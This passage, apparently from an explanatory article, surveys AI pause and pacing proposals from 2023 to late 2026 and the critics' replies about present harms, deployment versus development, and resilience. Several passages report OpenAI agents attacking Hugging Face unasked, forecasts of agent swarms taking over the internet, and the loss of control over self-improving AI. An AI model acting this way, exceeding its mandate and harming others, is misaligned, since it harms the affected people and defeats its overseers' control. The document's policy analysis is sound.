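# Whether proposals to pause AI address the right problem: the critics' arguments and the replies

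## What pause proposals ask for

A proposal to pause AI is a call to stop a stated part of the work on artificial intelligence until a set date or until a condition is met. The first to draw wide attention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. More than 30,000 people signed it, but AI companies did not stop. Campaigners, researchers and members of the US Congress have since proposed other pauses. By late 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, were calling for slower progress or for limits on it, though not for a halt.

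Critics have objected from the beginning that proposals to pause AI address the wrong problem. Some care more about the harm AI already does than about harm it may do later. Others think the danger lies in how people use AI or who controls it, and still others doubt that a pause would reach the countries and companies that matter. Each objection applies to some proposals much more than to others, so the wording of the proposals matters.

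A *pause* is a temporary stop, which can last anywhere from six months to however long it takes to meet some condition. A *moratorium* is a pause imposed by law or treaty. *Pacing*, the word company leaders chose in 2026, means slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it. People disagree about where pacing ends and a pause begins.

### Models, training and compute

The proposals concern large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model consists of a vast set of numbers, called weights, and *training* is the process of finding good values for them. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a program has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. *Development* covers both pretraining and the later stages, which shape how the model behaves, for example by rewarding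 it for finishing tasks.

*Deployment* means putting a model to use, whether by customers or by the company's own staff. Staff may have a new model write code or run experiments for the next model before anyone outside the company has seen it. A rule about public release doesn't cover this internal deployment.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so the models that qualify change. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and was long out of date by late 2026. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations, and more chips, faster chips or a longer run all raise the total. The 2023 letter's organisers suggested using the compute of a training run as a stand-in for how powerful the model will be, which a regulator could measure before the model exists.

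*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned model can be very competent and still work towards something nobody asked for. A model aligned with its user's intentions will also help a criminal, unless its developers have added safeguards.

*Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. Many people in this debate expect that, if it is ever built, it will come from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models do the research that produces more capable AI models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the full version as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) warns that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, people may be more likely to lose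 control of them, and much more depends on how well developers secure and monitor each one.

### Proposals to stop

The 2023 letter asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include every key actor, though Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify compliance. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter added that more powerful systems should come only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Read literally, that condition could extend the pause well beyond six months.

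Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for some twenty years, refused to sign. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the signatories were asking for too little. His TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions. His reason, as quoted by Business Insider, was that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He feared that solving alignment might take decades.

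The campaign group PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023, took its threshold from the letter, but its open-ended duration is closer to Yudkowsky's proposal. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls for a stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It thinks individual countries should start right away, especially the United States, because nearly all the leading companies are there. But it does not expect any country or company to give up its competitive position for long while others carry on, so it wants a global pause, with an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Pause World*, Elmore describes the request as an international treaty that could take many forms, and she would consider even a treaty between the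 United States and China alone an improvement.

PauseAI's threshold, set at GPT-4, was at the edge of what anyone could build in 2023. Companies have since passed it many times, so it would now forbid training models much weaker than ones already in daily use.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, from the organisers of the 2023 letter, avoids that difficulty by not mentioning GPT-4. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Under this wording, a company could keep training stronger models as long as it was not developing superintelligence. The prohibition's effect would therefore depend on who decides when that development has begun.

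In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined a ban with a pause in one bill. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Related plans with other targets include a bill for a moratorium on data centres and a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training.

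### Proposals to slow down

Employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, linked to it two months later when he adopted the phrase for his own goal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

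Two developments had changed his mind about speed. AI had begun to contribute heavily to building the next generation of AI, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, roughly like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
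2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei set no end date for pacing. He hoped it might provide "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

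Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, turned to legislation. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz complained on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei does not say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, which Mowshowitz considers the most interesting case. Anthropic had been less dismissive in June. Scientific American reported that the company floated a global mechanism to slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on the treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, on condition that the leading labs joined and could credibly show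 that they had slowed.

The November essay sets out five principles for a US federal law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a public release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also make the September essay's embedded evaluators compulsory.

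The fourth principle, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, is the closest the essay comes to proposing a pause. After a company finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait before using that model to improve the next one. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) puts the initial wait at roughly 60 to 90 days. A regulator could extend it considerably, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the limit to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Under the fifth principle, the law would moderate the rate of progress across the industry. Amodei suggests either capping the compute that companies spend on raising capabilities or, as he prefers, forbidding the training and deployment of models above a given capability level unless they meet safety standards for that level. An agency would set the thresholds.

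A few hours after the essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. It gives the same reason for building AI and for limiting it, which is that people should keep control of their future. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises the statement's two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and that these limits can rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

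The first principle assumes that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, a claim that few of the other texts make so plainly. If so, alignment alone would not be a good enough reason to lift the limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports Altman's view that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

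For the thresholds OpenAI favours a measure known as *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*₁ to the first word that actually comes next, *p*₂ to the second and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* ).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. Passing the first threshold would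 depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce any of this and what part governments would play.

Both companies had by then held back some of their own training. The table sets out what each text would require.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | Whom it would bind | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months; stronger systems only with confidence in their effects |
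| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | New large training runs | Everyone, worldwide | Nothing stated |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | Willing countries first, then all | Knowledge of how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
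| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence; advanced AI development | Developers under US law | Never for superintelligence; federal rules for the rest |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate at which capabilities improve | Frontier companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | Nothing stated |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new model to build the next; models that fail safety standards | Frontier companies under US law | 60–90 days or longer; meeting the standard |
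| OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress past capability thresholds | Frontier developers | Evidence of sufficient safeguards at each threshold |

The proposals in the last two rows are closer to the third than their wording suggests. PauseAI would forbid training until somebody shows how to do it safely. OpenAI would also make progress wait for evidence of safety, one threshold at a time, and Amodei would let an agency stop a model that lacked the required safeguards. The main difference is that PauseAI's rule would stop the leading companies from training stronger models as soon as it took effect, while the companies' rules would let them continue until a model reached a threshold or failed a test. If the thresholds are high or the tests easy, the companies may never have to stop.

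### The harms the authors have in mind

Loss of control comes up most often. In Yudkowsky's version, it ends with everyone dead. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his guess, and his essay gives no calculation to support it, but the attack he extrapolates from did happen.

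Misuse is a separate danger because in misuse the AI does what somebody wants. Amodei names cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The 2023 signatories worried about machine-made propaganda and also wrote about the extreme automation of jobs, which Amodei's essay describes as "serious economic disruption".

People cite the risk of concentrated power both for and against stopping AI development. In the 2023 letter, it is a reason to stop, and Fortune quotes the letter's demand that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Altman has warned of power gathering in a single person or company. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he told the UN Security Council that a small number of companies or countries should not hold the power of advanced AI. Amodei fears that authoritarian governments will gain that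 power, which is one of his reasons for not stopping.

The proposed restrictions mostly address the risk of losing control of AI. A waiting period gives researchers time to study a new model before developers use it to help build another, but it does little for a translator whose employer already relies on an older model.

### Four ways to miss the problem

A proposal can fail to address its problem in four ways. It can target the wrong harm, like a hospital that spends its infection budget on a rare tropical fever while its patients die of ordinary wound infections. It can act at the wrong stage, as a cap on car production would if it were meant to prevent drunk driving, which happens long after the car has left the factory. It can restrict the wrong input. When North American authorities tightened control of the cold medicine pseudoephedrine, methamphetamine producers switched to a different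 chemical. Or it can bind the wrong actors, as when one country limits the catch of its own fishing boats while its neighbours' fleets empty the same waters.

For AI, the stages are training, internal deployment and public release. The inputs include compute, data, research ideas and, increasingly, the labour of existing models. A limit on training runs affects compute, while Amodei's waiting period affects the labour of existing models. The actors are companies and governments, some of which are much easier to reach than others.

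Critics who think that loss of control is a fantasy, or that discrimination by today's systems matters more, object to the harm a proposal targets, and a better threshold will not persuade them. Critics who object to the stage, input or actors it covers accept the harm, at least for the sake of argument, but dispute whether the restriction would reduce it. Evidence can bear on their objections more directly, and a change of wording is sometimes enough to meet them. These objections are also matters of degree. A pause that binds only American companies misses everyone else, but it may still slow the frontier for a while if those companies are well ahead. None of the four objections is about a pause's downsides, and even a perfectly targeted pause could do more harm than good.

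## Present harms and future catastrophe

The oldest objection to a pause is that it guards against a disaster that may never come, while companies go on harming people with the AI they already sell. Critics raised it within days of the 2023 letter. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. AI systems already in use harm people.
2. Legislators, journalists and funders can attend to only so much.
3. Talk of extinction draws their attention away from the harms of today's systems.
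4. A pause on training stronger models does nothing about the systems already in use.
5. So pause campaigns leave the real problem alone and make it harder for anyone else to solve.

The conclusion contains two complaints. The first is that a pause does not address present harms. This is a limitation, but it is hardly a reason to oppose a pause, just as failing to prevent burglary is hardly a reason to oppose flood defences. The second, more serious complaint is that campaigning for a pause makes present harms worse. This depends on the claims about attention and on a premise that critics often leave unstated, that the future danger is imaginary or at least too small to deserve the attention it gets. If the danger is real and large, moving some attention towards it may be right.

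### What the critics of 2023 wanted instead

Some of the sharpest critics were researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first reference was to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned against the rush to build ever larger language models. On 31 March 2023 the four replied to the letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. DAIR (2023) named three kinds of harm that the signatories had passed over: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were spreading prejudice and damaging the supply of reliable information, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

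They wanted laws that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists and the workers traumatised by filtering the output of these models. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks. But people can fear an AI catastrophe without being longtermists. Yudkowsky and Amodei both warn of disasters that could strike people alive today.

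Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made their case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the signatories that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main risks, but thought the letter had picked the wrong version of each:

- **Misinformation.** The signatories feared a flood of propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that writing disinformation is easy and distributing it is hard, and that the greater danger was people relying on tools that produce plausible falsehoods. The news site CNET had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them.
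- **Jobs.** The signatories asked whether machines should take all the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment or credit, and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT.
- **Safety.** The signatories feared losing control of civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about security, since users had already coaxed confidential details out of nearly every chatbot, and hackers might soon hijack AI assistants that had access to personal data.

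They proposed taxing AI companies to fund the arts, and regulating each application under product safety and consumer protection rules, which fits their later theory of AI as a normal technology. They agreed that somebody should think about the long term, but complained that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen".

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between security and loss of control is harder to draw now. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was both a security breach and a company's failure to control its own models. Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed that the security risks they described needed no leap in capabilities. That was true of chatbots that leaked data, but the agents of 2026 were far more capable than anything in use when the pair wrote.

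Sasha Luccioni, then a researcher at Hugging Face, called the letter "misdirection" in Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. She wanted more transparency about the training data and capabilities of language models, or laws on where and when people can use them. Two months later, when company heads signed a statement on the risk of extinction, she said in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* that the statement moved public attention away from data consent, the legality of the systems and the false information they produce. She also made the separate charge that this suited the companies.

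In her 2023 TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*, Luccioni described a harm she had measured herself. Training the open language model Bloom used as much energy as 30 homes do in a year and emitted 25 tons of carbon dioxide. She said that similar models such as GPT-3 emitted 20 times more, and that technology companies were not disclosing their figures. She had helped create CodeCarbon, a program that estimates energy use and emissions during training so that developers can choose a cleaner option.

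Other critics cared most about discrimination and policing. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

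A pause would not address most of these harms. A face-recognition system that leads the police to the wrong man falls far below a threshold set at GPT-4, and stopping new training runs would not raise content moderators' wages. Gebru found it ironic that the signatories wanted to stop models stronger than GPT-4 but had not dealt with the concerns about GPT-4 itself. The exception is Luccioni's complaint about energy. She objected partly to the growth of the models, which by her figures had become 2,000 times larger in five years. A pause on training larger models would interrupt that growth, but it would not reduce the energy used to query existing ones.

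None of the critics' remedies rules out a pause. A legislature could require companies to disclose their training data and also forbid them to train more powerful models. The two agendas conflict only if legislators and the public lack the time or patience for both.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity makes members of the public less concerned about its present harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second in both the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its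 present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

Participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even after reading headlines about catastrophe. Those headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the February study and 0.12 in June, though the researchers could not rule out chance for the June increase after correcting for the number of comparisons.

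One result gave the critics some support. In the May study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger June study did not reproduce this fall. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The published *p*-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29 points either way, so the true effect could be a fall of about 0.2 points but is unlikely to be a fall of 0.4.

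This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. Hoes drew a similarly modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

But the critics' premise is about scarcity, and participants using a rating scale don't have to choose between harms. They can give every one a nine out of ten. A committee chair with four hearing days before the recess has to leave something out, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. The participants were also ordinary adults who had read five headlines once, so their answers don't measure how years of campaigning affect the people who write laws or award grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview of how people come to treat AI as human, similarly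 takes the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and what regulators attend to. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms harder to see.

The experiments also cannot show who gets to take part in discussions of AI regulation. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 Nature editorial, argued that talk of extinction lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate those discussions and leaves other communities out. That could happen even if the public's concerns did not change.

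The evidence on institutions is thinner. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported. They point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and organisations working on it still had funding. Swoboda and colleagues think the executives dominate because they were already rich and powerful, as tobacco and energy executives were before them.

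Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That is no reason to dismiss the paper's examples, but they show only that legislators did not abandon present harms. They don't refute the critics' claim, since a state that passed five bills might have passed eight if existential risk had not competed for attention. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. They also grant that Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, and compare it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss. The comparison does not quite answer the critics, because a topic that takes up most of a summit's agenda displaces others, even if it deserves the priority.

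A direct test of the distraction claim would track committee hearings, regulators' staff time and grant money over several years to see whether work on discrimination or labour shrank where extinction became a prominent concern. Neither paper includes such a test. On the present evidence, the claim looks weak for the public and remains unproven for institutions.

### The data-centre movement

In 2026 a large movement formed over the present harms of the data centres that AI companies were building across the United States. People who lived nearby objected to the noise, the water use and their rising electricity bills, and climate campaigners joined them. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, describes a former campaigns director of the Green New Deal Network who now helps connect local opponents in 40 states. Local opposition disrupted at least 75 projects worth about $130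 billion in the first four months of the year, according to Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election*. In June more than 500 groups, most of them environmental, asked Congress for a national moratorium, and in July New York's governor halted new data centres of the largest kind.

After news of the Hugging Face attack, the writer Jasmine Sun said on the podcast ChinaTalk that September that the AI safety camp and a public already angry about data centres had "collided". This surprised her because, she said, people on the left who distrusted the AI companies had long distrusted safety campaigners too, as part of the same Silicon Valley group. She gave Bernie Sanders much of the credit for persuading the left that the risk was real and not a marketing trick. She also thought the attack had done what years of talk about extinction had not, because journalists who had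 dismissed the warnings as speculation now had an event to report.

Sun's account is an observer's impression of a coalition only weeks old. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI and was on the same episode, doubted that the public cared much and thought the step from a hacking incident to human extinction was very large. Many opponents of data centres still avoid the idea of extinction. Truthout's *Everybody Hates Data Centers* mentions it once, as the most alarmist of several fears.

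Campaign researchers at Social Change Lab found the same order of priorities when they tested 11 arguments against AI on 3,467 people. They report in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, and extinction came last. This suggests that extinction is not crowding out other concerns among potential activists.

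These events count against the idea that attention to extinction always takes attention away from other concerns about AI, since anger about data centres and fear of losing control of AI grew in the same year. But in Sun's account, a present harm had already made people angry, and their anger then gave the safety campaigners a larger audience. The critics feared the reverse order, and her account does not show what happens when talk of extinction comes first, as it did in 2023, or how a legislature will divide its time once both groups want a bill.

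The two groups share a remedy. A moratorium on data centres spares a town's water supply, and it may also limit the compute available for training stronger models. But they would disagree about when to lift it. Residents who win cleaner power and lower bills might let the building go ahead, and some would be content to see it built in another state. Neither outcome would reassure someone who fears extinction. A pause on training alone would not address the residents' concerns, because companies could keep building data centres to run the models they already have. The artists and content moderators whom DAIR wrote about in 2023 would gain little from either measure.

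## Harm from developing AI and harm from using it

About two weeks after the 2023 letter appeared, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning research group, held an online discussion to explain why they opposed it. LeCun favoured regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development, because he thought this would only keep people from learning how to make AI better and safer.

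These critics object that a pause acts at the wrong stage. Training uses electricity and other people's writing, but the finished model harms nobody until someone uses it. They want the law to apply at that point, when the model might misread an X-ray or help someone commit fraud.

Narayanan and Kapoor built a general theory on this idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their 2023 reply to the letter had already favoured rules for each application.

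### Slow adoption and fast misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they don't use the word to mean minor. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and they think people can stay in control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress in AI into stages that move at different speeds. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is turning a method into products, and adoption is a person or organisation deciding to use one. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but a law firm needs more than that to use it for court filings. Somebody has to build a tool that prepares filings reliably, and the firm then has to change how its lawyers work.

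Invention can be fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages rarely are. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Safety also slows progress. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but they needed more than two decades because their mistakes happen on real roads.

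From this Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods does not directly influence AI's effects. They repeated the point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025. They argue that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society, so people have many chances to intervene and need not "fret as much" about how fast capabilities improve. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

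The job figures have so far fitted the theory. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson rejects their view of AI's dangers but accepts their view of its effect on work. American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and even some jobs that had seemed vulnerable were growing.

But even if AI's benefits arrive slowly, its harms may not. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators, while a criminal who wants to use AI to break into the hospital has to do none of this. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that an attacker need not go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They base their argument about misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. That is reasonable, but it weakens the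 claim that the speed of development hardly matters. If attackers can use a new model on the day they get it, the time between models affects how long defenders have to prepare.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, questioned Narayanan about limits on its speed in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation in the magazine Asterisk. The answer depends largely on how much agents can learn in simulation, where mistakes do little harm. If an agent trained that way can do messy real work with little further practice, progress no longer depends on the slow cycle of real-world practice that held back self-driving cars. AI companies also face fewer obstacles than hospitals or law firms, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it.

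### Thresholds, tools and the safety of models

Most pause proposals need a threshold that developers may not cross, such as the capability of GPT-4 or the arrival of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) that no such threshold marks a sudden change in AI's effects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can match people at most mental work, though the essay mentions a collection of more than 20 definitions.

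They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and its use soon changed world politics. A company that announces AGI will have shown how a model behaves in tests, but the model's effect on the economy will depend on the products, firms and laws around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about danger depends on a distinction between capability and power. *Capability* is what a system can do when given a task. *Power* is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people connect it to. A model that writes excellent malicious code has little power on a computer with no network. They think people can withhold power from models however capable the models become, and that companies will have commercial reasons to do so because poorly supervised AI makes costly mistakes. They admit they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement,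 which might have some sudden effects, and want early-warning systems for it.

A threshold can be useful even if nothing sudden happens when it is crossed. A driver's reflexes don't collapse at the legal alcohol limit, but the risk rises with each drink, and the police need a specific limit to enforce. To make the case against capability thresholds, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also have to show that capability is a poor guide to danger.

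Narayanan and Kapoor had made that case in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), which compares a model nobody can misuse to a computer nobody can use for bad things. Their later example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails to steal passwords. The attacker might have a model collect personal details from social media, pick out targets and write a persuasive message. A marketing department could ask for the same things, and only the attacker's own software shows the purpose they serve together. The model can't distinguish the requests it should refuse, and if its developer trains it to refuse more of them, honest users get less help. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no meaningful basis for choosing an amount of training compute above which models count as dangerous.

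*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply, accepted part of this. It argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. This seems right. Phishing is also an unusually good example for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the attacker splits the crime into harmless pieces and combines them himself. An agent that plans and carries out a whole break-in combines the pieces itself, so the harmful plan is no longer hidden from the model. Measuring what the agent can do alone therefore gives at least some guide to the danger.

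Other critics dispute that AI will remain a tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, argues that people can't count on controlling advanced AI without technical breakthroughs, though it accepts some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions. Its author acknowledges a large overlap with Scott Alexander's earlier *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* draws on an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. Executives who did this would formally remain in charge, but it is hard to see what their control would consist of. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that companies should keep more control than that, but the case against a pause also needs a prediction that companies will.

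### Restricting models or strengthening defences

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the word *nonproliferation* from nuclear arms control for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on chips, licences to build or release powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Resilience* is the capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source.

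They doubt that nonproliferation can work for long, because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. They also think it creates dangers. If only a few companies may build models, many products will depend on the same one, and a single flaw will expose them all, as flaws in Microsoft Windows did when worms spread through it in the 2000s. Fewer researchers will also have the deep access that safety work needs.

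Under nonproliferation, a licence lets approved companies carry on, while PauseAI's global pause would stop the leading companies as well. The worry about concentrated power therefore applies less to a pause, although the present leaders would keep their best models. The doubts about enforcement apply to both policies.

Suppose a developer trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A criminal gets hold of it, finds a flaw in a hospital's records system, locks the records and demands money. A nonproliferation policy tries to keep the model away from the criminal. Under a resilience policy, the software's makers use similar models to find the flaw first, and the hospital installs the repair promptly and keeps backups in case an attack still succeeds. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts resilience measures into those that avoid harmful uses, those that defend against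 the initial harm and those that remedy its consequences. It argues that many approaches to AI safety neglect all three in favour of stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

The May 2026 essay cites precedents from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, the response was to pay people who reported flaws, build safer browsers and operating systems, and repair software faster, without restricting access to computers. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software strange inputs until something breaks, have for years found far more flaws than any person could. Anyone can download them, but defenders had the advantage because they had deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

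Fuzzers are an imperfect precedent for today's AI agents. A fuzzer finds a flaw, but a skilled person has to work out how to exploit it. An agent may do both, which would remove some of the labour that used to limit attackers. Agents may also help defenders write a fix, but organisations such as hospitals still have to install it.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the essay in answer to Thompson, who had argued that AI develops dangerous abilities even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can sell. Thompson had not said exactly what he meant by the word, so they proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

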